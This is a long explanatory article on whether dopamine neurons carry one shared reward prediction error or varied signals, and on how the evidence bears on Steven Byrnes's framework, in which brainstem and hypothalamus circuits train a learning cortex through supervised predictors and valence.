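# Varied dopamine signals and the theory that the brainstem steers a learning cortex: what the evidence shows and what it means for AI safety

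## What is the classic theory of dopamine, and what would count as a departure from it?

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence other neurons, and it plays a part in movement, motivation and learning. Most of the neurons that release it have their cell bodies in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc). Their long fibres extend forward into much of the rest of the brain. Since the 1990s the leading account of these neurons has come from reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science. It holds that their brief bursts and dips of activity, known as phasic dopamine, carry a reward prediction error, which is roughly how much better or worse things have just turned out than the animal expected. In the classic version, called the single-signal theory, every dopamine neuron broadcasts the same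 error.

Later recordings showed more variety among dopamine neurons than the single-signal theory allows. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a framework in which an innate part of the brain trains a learning part with many separate signals, which would predict some kind of variety. Whether the recordings support his framework depends on how the variety they showed departs from the classic theory.

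Five other parts of the brain matter to the argument. The cortex, the folded outer sheet, handles perception, planning and much else. The striatum, a large structure beneath it, receives input from nearly the whole cortex and a dense supply of dopamine, and helps select actions. The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, learns to associate events with threat or reward. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones. The brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, reflexes and other inborn reactions. Its uppermost part is the midbrain, which contains the VTA and SNc.

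### Three results from monkeys

In the 1980s and 1990s the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. He first looked for signs of the movement problems seen in Parkinson's disease. The neurons' activity showed no clear relation to arm or eye movements, but they responded distinctly to food and juice (Schultz, 1998, *Predictive Reward Signal of Dopamine Neurons*).

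*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) sets out the three results on which the theory rests. In one task, a light comes on, the monkey touches a lever, and a drop of fruit juice follows. Early in training, when the juice is still a surprise, most dopamine neurons fire a short burst just after it. After several days, the monkey reaches for the lever as soon as it sees the light, and the neurons now fire at the light and no longer respond to the juice. If the monkey then makes a mistake and gets no juice, firing drops below its resting rate when the juice was due. That dip comes more than a second after the light, with nothing in between to trigger it, so the brain must be keeping track of when the juice should arrive.

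Experiments that changed the timing of the reward support this. Schultz reports that when juice came half a second or a second late, the neurons dipped at the usual time and fired when the juice arrived. When it came early, they fired at once and did not dip later, as though the early delivery had cancelled the expectation.

The pattern has been replicated across many species and tasks, as Eshel and Steinberg (2018) describe in *Learning what to approach*. They also describe experiments in which researchers switched dopamine neurons on or off. Artificial bursts and artificial dips were each enough to make animals learn, which is good evidence that the signal causes learning.

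### The formula

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is an algorithm that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the early 1980s. The learner tries to estimate the value of each moment, V, meaning the sum of all the reward still to come. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A learner could wait until the end of a trial and then check its estimates against what it got, but it would have to remember every estimate it had made on the way. TD learning avoids this. If the estimates are right, the value of the present moment equals the reward that arrives in the next step plus the discounted value of the moment after it. Any mismatch is an error, δ (delta), available immediately:

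δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives during the step. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(now), so each prediction moves towards the one that follows it. *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning* (Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski, 1996) was the first full statement of the idea that dopamine carries δ.

We can check that it reproduces the monkey results by dividing a trial into waiting, light, pause and juice. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. In a fully trained monkey, V(pause) = 1 because juice comes next, and V(light) = 0.9 because juice is one step further away. V(waiting) is about 0 because the light comes on at unpredictable times, and the value after the juice is 0.

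| Event | r | γV(next) | V(now) | δ | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, before any training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | burst |
| Light, after training | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | +0.81 | burst |
| Light gives way to pause, after training | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | no change |
| Juice arrives as expected | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| Expected juice does not arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | dip |

The same arithmetic explains how the burst moves from the juice to the light. Suppose the learner corrects each value by half the error. On the first trial, only the juice produces an error. That error is 1, so V(pause) rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from light to pause produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which raises V(light) to about 0.23. The error at the juice falls to 0.5. On the third trial, the light produces an error of about 0.2, its first.

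Real neurons fit this only approximately. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, points out that a neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so dips cannot get as large as bursts can. Byrnes (2021), in *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, notes that during training the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice fades, which is the reverse of the order in the example above. This second mismatch is a problem for the simple TD formula, but not for the separate claim that dopamine neurons carry one common signal, since they could all share the same learning curve. The dispute over Byrnes's framework is mostly about the common signal.

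### One number, sent everywhere

The formula does not require every neuron to carry the same δ. People read the theory that way partly because early recordings showed similar responses across dopamine neurons. In Schultz's 1998 review, about 75% of them fired when a monkey touched a hidden morsel of food, and 55–70% fired at learned cues. The neurons did not distinguish one food or drink from another. Only 14% responded to unpleasant events such as a puff of air to the hand, and most of those also responded to rewards. Most of the neurons that did not fire at rewards did not respond to anything the experimenters tried. *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (Hollerman and Schultz, 1998) found similar responses in the VTA and the SNc. Schultz concluded that the population as a whole emits a scalar, or single number.

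Anatomy also supported this view, because the wiring of dopamine neurons suits a broadcast much better than separate messages to particular neurons. According to Schultz's review, a macaque has roughly 100,000 dopamine neurons in each substantia nigra and 31 million neurons in each striatum. Each dopamine fibre has around 500,000 release points in the striatum, and the dopamine leaks out of the synapses into the surrounding tissue. A common signal also makes computational sense, because an animal choosing between food and water must at some point compare them on one scale.

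Schultz and colleagues recognized the limits of a single error signal. A learner that receives only a broadcast error cannot tell which stimulus caused it, and may learn to approach food when it is thirsty. They expected other brain structures to identify the kind of reward, and they suggested that cortical regions might become more sensitive to dopamine when active, so that each region learned mainly from its own wrong predictions. So even in 1997 the theory combined one broadcast signal with considerable local variation in how the receiving regions used it.

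The single-signal theory makes a sharp prediction all the same. The response of neuron *i* should be

response = gᵢ × δ + noise

where the gain gᵢ is a fixed property of the neuron. Some neurons respond loudly and some faintly, and a silent one has a gain near zero. But if an experimenter plots one neuron's average responses to many events against another's, the points should fall on a straight line through the origin.

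Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*. They gave thirsty mice drops of water from 0.1 to 20 microlitres and recorded from 40 neurons in the lateral VTA, which they had identified as dopamine neurons by making them sensitive to light. The largest drop raised firing by 2 spikes a second in some neurons and by almost 30 in others, but a single curve, multiplied by one number per neuron, explained on average 84% of the variation in a neuron's responses. Giving each neuron its own threshold did not improve the fit. In a second task, with 31 neurons, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% probability of water. These expectations reduced the response to the water by about 8%, 54% and 80% respectively, and the proportions were much the same from neuron to neuron.

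This is the best evidence for the single-signal theory, but it is narrow. The mice did little except sniff and drink, there was only one kind of reward, and the 40 neurons came from a cluster that Eshel and colleagues had grouped by their brief responses to reward. Neurons that respond alike under those conditions could still respond differently when an animal has more to do.

A neuron's failure to show the classic response is weak evidence of a departure from the theory, because noise can hide the response. In rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) found the classic pattern in the average, but only 13 of 44 neurons fired significantly more for unexpected reward, and only 7 fired significantly less when reward was omitted. The comparison used just five trials at each end of a block, so many neurons may have carried the signal too weakly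 to reach significance. A neuron that responds reliably to something else is much stronger evidence of a departure.

### A grade or the right answer

In reinforcement learning the learner gets a grade for what it did, whereas in supervised learning it gets the right answer. *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) illustrates this with someone looking for mobile phone reception. The signal bars grade the spot where the caller is standing but don't show where reception is better or which way to walk, so the caller has to try other places and compare. In the supervised version, somebody would tell the caller where reception is best in a number of example locations.

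A right answer contains more information than a grade. One can always turn right answers into grades by scoring how close the learner came, but Barto and Dietterich explain that there is no general way to recover right answers from grades.

A brain can send the same grade to every circuit, because a grade concerns the animal's whole situation, but each circuit needs its own right answer, which is useful only for correcting that circuit's output. Byrnes gives the example of a circuit in the amygdala that learns when to flinch. Suppose a puff of air hits an animal's face and the brainstem triggers a flinch. If the amygdala circuit had predicted 0.2 for the need to flinch and the right answer was 1, its error is +0.8. If a neighbouring circuit had predicted 0.5 for the need to salivate and the right answer was 0, its error is −0.5. The overall reward prediction error might be −1, because the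 event was unpleasant. If unexpected juice arrives a minute later, the flinch error is about zero while the other two are positive. No fixed scaling factor converts any one of these signals into another.

The term "supervisory signal" has two meanings here. Schultz and colleagues described dopamine as a supervisory signal for changing synapses, meaning that it corrects one prediction, that of overall reward, as in TD learning. In the argument over Byrnes's framework, the term refers more narrowly to a signal that gives a particular circuit the output it should have produced.

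### Four kinds of departure

Dopamine neurons could break the straight-line rule in several ways, and only one of them is distinctive of Byrnes's framework.

Neurons may respond differently to the same reward. One might react strongly to good surprises and weakly to bad ones while another does the opposite, or one might not respond until a reward reaches a certain size. A plot of one such neuron's responses against another's would be a bent line. This would be a modest amendment to the classic theory, because there would still be one reward and every neuron would still compare it with an expectation. The common response curve in the lateral VTA is evidence against at least the version in which neurons have different thresholds.

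A larger change is for different neurons to track different learned features. An animal's expectation of reward combines contributions from features such as a light, a tone and its position in a maze. A dopamine neuron that receives only the light's contribution will respond to the light but not to the tone. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) describes a model in which each neuron computes its own error from whichever features reach it through the cortex and striatum. Such feature-specific errors make neurons respond very differently from one another while an animal is working towards a reward, but much more similarly when the juice arrives, because r is common to all of them. The variety comes from learning, so innate circuits need to supply only the one reward.

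Some dopamine neurons may track things other than reward. Schultz (2019), in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, still holds that most dopamine neurons carry a reward prediction error, but he lists smaller, slower and more varied changes that go with movement, vigour, motivation and spatial choice. He also describes an early response to a stimulus's physical intensity or novelty, which gives way to the reward signal within a fraction of a second. *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center* cites reports of mammalian dopamine neurons that respond to threat, novelty, movement or anything striking, and that often project to different parts of the striatum. Such signals need not be prediction errors, and some may not drive learning.

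Finally, different innate targets may train different circuits, as in the flinching and salivation example. Every neuron would then carry an error, but each error would be measured against a different right answer. Genetically specified circuits in the brainstem or hypothalamus would supply those answers. Byrnes's 2021 post also allowed for reinforcement learning with a special reward for one subsystem. He has since flagged important errors in the post, mostly about anatomy, but kept the broad picture.

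A single recording will often fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, a neuron that fires when a puff of air hits the animal's face might be responding to the force of the puff, or it might carry the error for a flinch. One way to separate these explanations is to train the animal to expect a puff after a tone, then play the tone alone. If the neuron carries an error in overall reward, its firing should rise, because no puff is better than the expected puff. If it carries a flinch error, its firing should fall, at least in the simplest version of the idea, because the circuit predicted a flinch that the brainstem never triggered. If it responds to force or surprise, its firing should do neither, provided it behaves like the dopamine response to pictures that Schultz's 2019 review describes, where an unexpected picture raised firing and a missing one produced no dip.

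## What does the framework say the brainstem, hypothalamus and cortex each do?

The flinch circuit is one small part of Steven Byrnes's account of how a brain learns what to want and what to do. Byrnes has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and worked as a physicist before he became a research fellow at the Astera Institute, according to the page for his talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*. He set out the account in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of posts he began publishing in 2022 and was still revising in June 2026. The series is about how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learned and thought on the same principles as a human brain. To work that out, Byrnes needs a theory of where a brain's goals come from, and dopamine is one part of that theory.

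### Two forerunners

In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed that the brain, like a machine-learning system, learns by reducing cost functions, which measure how badly a network is doing its job. They argued that cost functions differ between brain areas and change as the animal grows up. For example, an area for recognizing faces might first learn to detect anything that looks like two dots above a line. Later it might learn to pick out important expressions, using error signals from areas that deal with social reward.

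They also explained why a large network learns poorly from a single number. If every neuron varies its activity a little and all of them receive the same signal about whether the overall result improved, the effects of the other neurons mask each neuron's own contribution. This noise grows in proportion to the number of neurons. More specific signals would make learning faster, which is also Byrnes's main reason for expecting them. The 2016 proposal is less strict than his about where the signals come from, because it allows learned circuits to help compute them. It also contains less about dopamine, and Byrnes reads it as concentrating on another chemical messenger, acetylcholine.

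The other forerunner is PVLV (pronounced "Pavlov"), a computer model from Randall O'Reilly's group. *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) divides the work of the TD formula between two learning systems. A "learned value" system in the amygdala produces the dopamine burst at a cue, such as the light in Schultz's task. A "primary value" system in the lower part of the striatum cancels the burst at an expected reward and produces the dip when the reward fails to arrive. The model has two systems because experiments can separate the two effects. When the reward comes more than about four seconds after the cue, dopamine neurons learn to fire at the cue but still fire at the reward, even after very long training.

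The PVLV model has separate predictions for different outcomes, such as different kinds of reward, and merges them only at the last step into a dopamine signal that is effectively one number. A second dopamine unit in the model represents the small groups of neurons that burst at unpleasant events. A brain could therefore hold many separate predictions without having many separate dopamine signals, so evidence for the predictions doesn't by itself show that the signals are separate.

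Byrnes took from PVLV the idea that different zones of the amygdala handle different things, but he objected to the merging. An animal short of salt may salivate because something good is coming, while an animal that has just had too much salt may salivate because something bad is coming. If the brain counted salivation as a good sign, it would sometimes learn the wrong lesson. Mollick replied that in PVLV, information about the body's state can reach the striatum through the hypothalamus and the prefrontal cortex. That meets part of the objection, though Byrnes still thought the learning would go wrong.

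### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part "learns from scratch". The outputs of such a part initially help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through experience. Genes set its overall wiring and learning rules, but not what it learns. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, he places more than 90% of the human brain by volume in this class, which he calls the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala, hippocampus (important for memory) and cerebellum (which helps to coordinate movement). The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Recordings from dopamine neurons cannot settle whether so much of the brain learns from scratch.

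Byrnes describes the Steering Subsystem as a large collection of specific rules, like the part of a tax program that attaches a certain form whenever a company is based in California. When the animal is cold, the subsystem raises goosebumps. When the animal is short of food, the subsystem produces hunger, starts rewarding the cortex for finding food, reduces fertility and dulls pain. Some of the rules work without learning. Mice, for instance, seem to have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run.

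Other rules produce training signals, which give the subsystem its name. Byrnes uses these signals to explain why a squirrel's cortex and a human's end up doing such different things, although both run broadly similar learning algorithms. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a human's might reward gaining social status.

The obstacle to this arrangement is that the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent a learned idea, so it cannot connect those neurons to an innate reaction. Each brain builds its ideas of debt, popularity or soy sauce in the Learning Subsystem, from its own experience. The same problem applies to simple visual patterns. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to represent a dark shape growing larger overhead, but the genome cannot specify which cells will do it.

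This is why, on Byrnes's account, the brain processes sensory input twice. The visual cortex finds whatever patterns are useful to the individual, while the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, detects a few patterns that mattered to the individual's ancestors. Taste likewise has one processing area in the cortex and another in the brainstem. But the Steering Subsystem's own sensory processing gives it no access to ideas. A person's hunger, fear or pride can respond to a thought about next week only if something translates the thought into terms that innate circuits can use, and in the framework learned predictors do this.

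Byrnes acknowledges that the division resembles the old theory of a "reptilian" brain under a newer, rational one. He rejects that theory's account of evolution, because the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. He also rejects the idea that one subsystem holds a person's urges and the other their ideals. In his view, a hunger striker's wish to eat and wish for freedom both depend on innate drives and learning.

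### Predicting a moment ahead

The basic component is a circuit that Byrnes describes in the fourth post, *The short-term predictor*. It has one output and two kinds of input. The context input can be any signals from around the brain, relevant or not. The supervisor input shows what the output should have been.

Suppose a golfer often hears a shout of "fore" and gets hit in the face by a ball half a second later. When the ball hits, the brainstem triggers a flinch and sends a supervisory signal. The predictor strengthens its connections from whichever context signals tend to be active about, say, 0.3 seconds before that signal. After enough hits, the shout alone triggers the flinch.

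An innate reflex would work from birth, whereas this circuit has to learn from its mistakes. But the circuit can use cues that no ancestor met, including ones that exist only as learned patterns, such as the knowledge that one is on a golf course. It also learns faster than it would by trial and error, because the supervisor supplies the right answer. Byrnes argues that evolution will have used this kind of supervision wherever the brainstem could work out the right answer after the event. When a mathematician's proof fails, no circuit can work out what the right proof would have been, so the only signal available is how good or bad the result was.

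He estimates that the cerebellum contains about 300,000 of these predictors by dividing its 15 million main output cells by 50, roughly the number that seem to work together in mice. Neuroscientists widely agree that the cerebellum does some kind of supervised learning, so it isn't unusual to propose that a brain region has its own corrective signals. The claim about what these predictors forecast is his own, and he says the rest of the framework would still hold if it were wrong.

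### Predicting further ahead

A third of a second is enough warning for a flinch, but an animal also benefits from preparing for a meal that is minutes away. Byrnes gives the example of producing digestive enzymes. In his model, the predictor learns to predict further ahead by using its own output as a training signal.

Innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem control a switch with two settings. In override mode, they have evidence of their own and impose an answer. If food is in the mouth and enzymes are short, they set production high. If production has been high for a long time and no food has come, they set it low. In defer-to-predictor mode they have no such evidence, so they produce whatever amount the predictor's output calls for, and they send the same value back as the supervisory signal. The error that drives learning is therefore

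error = R − (output a moment ago), in override mode

error = (output now) − (output a moment ago), in defer-to-predictor mode

where R is the value that the innate circuits impose.

Suppose an animal is waiting, and its context stays the same because neither its surroundings nor its thoughts change. Occasional overrides set production at 10 three times in four, and otherwise at 0. Between overrides, however long the wait, the output does not change, the error is zero and the animal learns nothing. If the output is 4, each override of 10 produces an error of +6 and each override of 0 produces an error of −4. Over four typical overrides these add up to 3 × 6 − 4 = +14, so the output rises. If the output is 9, the total is 3 × 1 − 9 = −6, so it falls. At 7.5 the total is 3 × 2.5 − 7.5 = 0, so the output settles around 7.5, shifting slightly with each override.

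The predictor's output has become the average value of the next override. It is 7.5 both an hour and a moment beforehand, because the predictor uses only the context, which is the same at both times. When food arrives, the override raises production to 10. Byrnes points out that the heart similarly races before an expected fright, then beats even faster when it comes.

If the context changes, the predictor can learn without an override. Suppose its output is 2 while a person works at a desk, and rises to 7.5 when they get on a bus to go to lunch. The new output is the target for the old one, so the error is +5.5, and next time the output at the desk will be a little higher. This is TD learning with no reward at that step and no discounting.

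In the light-and-juice example, TD learning carried the error back by only one step per trial. With steps of 0.3 seconds, someone would need to go on about ten million holidays to learn to look forward to one a month away. Byrnes answers that some of the context lasts. The thought of getting lunch is active on the bus and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch can teach the predictor to respond to that thought whenever it occurs. The predictor then has little to learn, but the cortex must already have done the harder learning needed to represent "getting lunch" as one lasting thought.

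Byrnes cites a story told by the psychiatrist David Burns as a possible real case. As a schoolboy with a fear of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a tall ladder for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly and permanently disappeared. In Byrnes's interpretation, the fear predictors were sustaining their own output until an innate circuit imposed calm, and that override retrained them. The story fits the model well, but one person's recollection is not enough to establish whether a brainstem circuit ended the fear.

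### The next override or the sum of rewards

When the same circuit predicts how good things will be, it plays the role of the value function V in reinforcement learning. However, Byrnes's V estimates only the next override, rather than the sum of all future rewards as in the textbook version. An override replaces the old prediction, whereas a textbook reward is added to the rewards still to come.

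Byrnes's reason is partly introspective. Suppose a stubbed toe counts as −1 for every second it hurts. Without discounting, the textbook value just before the accident is −20 if the pain will last 20 seconds and −40 if it will last 40. Under the switch rule, it is −1 in both cases. Byrnes finds that he does not think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and that five minutes later he could not say which was which. He recognizes that this is modest evidence. The textbook sum could produce the same judgements if the reward depended on the current value, and he suspects the brain does something between the two.

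Byrnes argues that the switch rule need not make an animal short-sighted, even though a sweet now would seem to stop it from taking account of a disaster tomorrow. He says a person who knows about the disaster will think of it, and that thought is part of the context that the predictor scores. Foresight therefore again depends on what the cortex brings to mind.

The two rules agree in a game such as Go, where the only reward comes at the end, but they differ slightly on Schultz's monkeys. If juice is the only override and there is no discounting, the predictor will learn to expect juice all through the wait for the light, because juice always comes next. The light would then not raise the prediction or cause a burst, contrary to the recordings. Discounting, which Byrnes leaves out only for simplicity, would solve this, as would occasional overrides to zero during the wait.

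Another of Byrnes's additions would also let the toy model reproduce the burst at the light, the most famous result in the field. Suppose an alarm reminds someone of an appointment while they are considering a step in their maths homework. Whether the appointment is good or bad is no evidence about the maths, so Byrnes proposes that an event which grabs attention briefly switches learning off, perhaps through a pause in certain striatal neurons that release acetylcholine. If the light briefly switched off learning in a waiting monkey, the waiting period would never take on the value of the juice. Without one of these additions, the bare model does not reproduce the burst.

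### Does the predictor really predict?

Byrnes calls the circuit a toy model and says he has run through it in his head but has not simulated it. Some readers have looked for ways it might fail.

One reader disputed that the output predicts the next override. The innate circuits stop enzyme production only after too many enzymes have built up, which will rarely happen while the output is low. The next override will therefore almost certainly increase production, yet the output stays low, as it should if dinner is hours away. The reader suggested that the circuit might be better described as part of a control system, like a thermostat, than as something that makes predictions.

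Byrnes replied that his claim is about the fixed point, where learning eventually settles. Suppose the context never changes. At an output of 2, perhaps 90% of overrides are 0 and 10% are 10, so the average override is 1 and learning lowers the output. At 1.8, fewer enzymes build up and only 85% of overrides are 0, so the average is 1.5 and the output keeps falling. At 1.7, the share is 83% and the average override equals the output, so learning stops.

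The reply works for this kind of case. If the average override always falls smoothly as the output rises, the two are equal at exactly one level, and slow learning will approach that level from either side. But the output then helps to bring about the correction it matches, so it is no longer a forecast of an independent event, as Byrnes accepted. To test the model, researchers would have to find the corrections and see whether they average out, not just check whether some neuron's activity forecasts meals. Byrnes also accepted that some arrangements would teach the circuit nothing. For example, if the innate circuits always imposed whatever the output already was, any output would count as correct.

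Another reader noticed that an output that rises and falls every 0.3 seconds has zero error, as a constant output does, because it matches itself 0.3 seconds later. The loop could therefore oscillate indefinitely. Byrnes agreed about the error, but replied that a predictor that depends only on an unchanging context must give an unchanging output, and that goosebumps do not flicker on and off several times a second. His first point is true of the equation, but real neurons have their own rhythms, so a simulation would better show whether the loop is stable.

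### How thoughts get their scores

In the full framework, many long-term predictors work in parallel. Byrnes calls the learned part of each one a Thought Assessor. One predicts goosebumps, and others predict crying, eating or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. His estimates of their number range from dozens to thousands. Their outputs form what he calls a scorecard. The genome fixes the scorecard's headings, so everyone has one for goosebumps, and each brain learns how to fill in the scores. No one has a heading for debt, but a person in debt can learn to get a surge of cortisol at the thought of it.

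In this way, an innate circuit can respond to an idea it cannot represent. Suppose someone pictures kittens shivering in the rain. The cortical neurons that represent the scene also provide context to the assessor that predicts crying. If their activity has accompanied tears before, the score for crying rises, and the Steering Subsystem may produce tears. The innate circuits only need to register afterward whether crying was called for, which a fixed rule can do without identifying kittens.

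The heading with a special role is valence, a single value for how good or bad the current thought is, all things considered. Unlike the score for goosebumps, which affects the skin, valence determines whether the thought itself continues. Byrnes describes the cortex as a Thought Generator, where a thought is roughly whatever the cortex is doing at the time, including perceiving, remembering and planning. Its thoughts are limited by what it has learned about the world and by sensory input, so someone looking at an empty desk cannot sincerely believe that a cat is sitting on it. Within those limits, the cortex generates a thought, the assessors score it, and the Steering Subsystem sends back a valence. A strongly positive valence strengthens the thought, so that it can guide action and call up further thoughts, while a strongly negative one removes it and the cortex generates another.

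When someone feels cold and thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs, the assessor for valence guesses a positive value, based on what it learned from earlier sweaters. The brainstem's own senses neither confirm nor contradict this guess, so the Steering Subsystem uses it as the actual valence. That keeps the plan going for the thirty seconds it takes to climb the stairs. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits that respond to warmth and touch override the guess with a positive valence. If this valence is higher than the guess, the assessor learns to guess higher next time. Other assessors can be in different modes at the same time; for example, goosebumps can be under override while valence is not.

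The actual valence can also differ from the guess because of other scores on the card. Suppose a rat has learned that a lever signals a mouthful of horribly salty water, and then becomes short of salt for the first time in its life. The valence guess, trained on past experience, is still negative. But another assessor predicts the taste of salt, and an innate rule makes that taste very good for an animal short of salt. The Steering Subsystem can then override the guess before the rat tastes salt again. Byrnes uses this to explain experiments on salt-deprived rats. A learner that stored only one value for the lever would have to taste the water again to learn that the value had changed.

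In this framework, people often decide by comparing thoughts one after another. A person thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keeps whichever thought has the better valence. Byrnes allows that some options compete in parallel, especially in the first fraction of a second. But he argues that a complete thought is a pattern spread over much of the cortex, so two of them would need many of the same neurons at once.

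The Steering Subsystem has no understanding of the world and no plans, so it is not a second mind that judges the first. A person could plan to surgically alter their own hypothalamus, and if the thought scored well enough, their hypothalamus would help keep them motivated to do it.

### What the framework claims about dopamine

Byrnes's 2021 post, *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, divided brief dopamine signals into three categories, which he compared to a teacher's marks on a test.

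| Dopamine signal in 2021 | Mark on the test | Example | Place in the current account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward prediction error | A grade for the whole test | A plan turned out better than expected | Trains the valence guess |
| Local reward prediction error | A grade for one page | A bird's song came out well | Kept, but mostly left out of the series |
| Supervised error | The right answer to one question | The animal should have flinched | Trains a visceral Thought Assessor |

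The argument for local rewards is that a shared reward can reinforce one part of a system for another part's success. Byrnes imagines a spaceship whose pilot and gunner receive a single score. If the pilot flies brilliantly while the gunner misses every shot, the gunner may learn to keep missing. Similarly, a circuit that controls a muscle might learn faster from a reward for quick, economical movement than from one based on how the animal is doing overall. The clearest example he found was in songbirds, where the dopamine neurons that carry errors about singing are the small minority that project to the song system.

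A local reward can have the opposite sign from the main one. If part of the visual system directs attention to a lion hidden in the grass, the discovery is bad for the animal, but that part of the brain should be rewarded so that it does the same again. So a dopamine neuron that bursts at something unpleasant could be carrying an ordinary reward error for one subsystem rather than a supervised error.

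Byrnes no longer holds the post's account of how the brain computes reward prediction errors. He now claims that each Thought Assessor is usually a group of the striatum's main output neurons, or of similar neurons in neighbouring structures. Each group sends its score to a particular part of the Steering Subsystem, and one or more dopamine neurons of its own bring back the supervisory signal, directly or through other cells. In the central amygdala, for instance, he expects dozens of small zones, each with its own innate targets and returning signal, though he says he lacks solid evidence either way.

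The claim is compatible with much of the single-signal theory. Byrnes assigns most of the striatum and related structures to a few assessors: the one for valence and its counterparts in the systems with local rewards. The visceral Thought Assessors, which predict bodily reactions, occupy a smaller area made up of parts of the amygdala, the nearby lateral septum, and the outer shell of the nucleus accumbens, which is in the lower striatum. If that is right, a large share of dopamine neurons should carry much the same valence error, which would fit the common response curve that Eshel and colleagues found in the lateral VTA. The claim differs from the single-signal theory in what it predicts for the neurons that project to the visceral areas.

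Even dopamine neurons tied to the same assessor could vary somewhat. Byrnes suggests that the brain may train several predictors on one target, with some reacting more strongly to undershooting and others to overshooting. In the earlier example with overrides of 10 and 0, a predictor that weights both errors equally settles at 7.5. One that gives undershooting three times as much weight settles at 9, and one that does the reverse settles at 5. Together, their predictions provide some information about the range of possible outcomes as well as the average. Dopamine neurons attached to these predictors would differ modestly from one another but still share a single reward.

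The framework is less definite about what a visceral dopamine neuron should do at a given moment. Byrnes says that dopamine might carry the supervisory signal, the error, or the negative of either one, and that the choice doesn't matter for his purposes. But it greatly changes what an experimenter should see after withholding an expected puff of air. A neuron that carries the flinch error should dip, while one that carries the negative of that error should burst. A neuron that carries the supervisory signal may do neither, because no flinch was needed. Until the framework specifies which of these dopamine carries, a single neuron's response to the missing puff cannot count strongly against it. A better test would be whether neurons that project to different visceral zones track different bodily reactions, and whether each group follows one rule across many events.

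## How much do dopamine neurons differ from one another?

Under Byrnes's framework, many dopamine neurons could share one valence error while others follow separate bodily reactions. Experimenters have found both uniform groups of dopamine neurons and groups that differ sharply, depending on which neurons they sampled and what the animal was doing.

### Evidence for a shared signal

The best evidence for uniformity is still Eshel and colleagues' finding that dopamine neurons in the lateral VTA share a response curve, scaled up or down for each neuron. The scaling factor that fitted a neuron's response to unexpected water also predicted its response to expected water. For a 2.5-microlitre drop of water, expectation lowered three neurons' responses from 3.3 to 1.5, 5.5 to 2, and 7.5 to 3 spikes a second, reductions of 55% to 64%.

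When the same event is repeated, a neuron randomly fires a little more on some trials than on others. Eshel and colleagues found that these fluctuations also tended to match within 23 pairs of dopamine neurons. The match almost disappeared when they compared one neuron's activity with its partner's on the next trial, so slow drift over the session could not explain it. They concluded that dopamine neurons probably receive similar inputs, and that a cell in the striatum might receive nearly the whole signal from a single dopamine neuron.

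Eshel and colleagues also tested unpleasant events. Neurons that responded strongly to water generally had larger dips in firing when expected water failed to arrive and when a puff of air hit the mouse's face, as the single-signal theory predicts. However, some neurons that responded weakly to water fired slightly more after the puff, and no fixed gain can turn a dip into a rise. The sound of the air valve may have contributed to this rise, because it resembled that of the water valve and seemed to cause a brief burst of firing before the dip. The researchers left the early burst out of their measurements, but some of it could have carried over.

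They did not sample the medial VTA or the SNc, where neurons might behave differently.

### More variety in a maze

In *Specialized coding of sensory, motor and cognitive variables in VTA dopamine neurons*, Engelhard, Finkelstein and colleagues (2019) used a more demanding task. A mouse with its head fixed in place ran on a ball in front of a screen showing a T-shaped maze. As it ran up the stem, white towers appeared briefly on the left and right. If it turned towards the side where more towers had appeared, it got water. If it turned the other way, it heard a tone and had to wait three seconds. The mice chose correctly on about 78% of trials.

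The team recorded from 303 dopamine neurons in 20 mice, and all but 11 of the neurons were in the VTA. They used calcium imaging, in which neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each aspect of the task contributed to each neuron's activity.

| What the neurons responded to | Share of neurons | Average contribution to the activity the model explained |
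|---|---|---|
| Speed, acceleration or direction of view | 45% | 32% |
| Whether the previous trial ended in reward | 31% | 18% |
| Position in the stem | 30% | 22% |
| Towers | 25% | 15% |
| Whether the coming choice would be correct | 23% | 14% |
| Reward, after the choice | 77% | 75% |

The first five rows of the table cover the run up the stem, and the last covers the two seconds after the outcome. During the run, the neurons differed even in the direction of their responses, with some firing more as the mouse advanced and others firing less. After the outcome they were much more alike, and most fired more for water than for no water.

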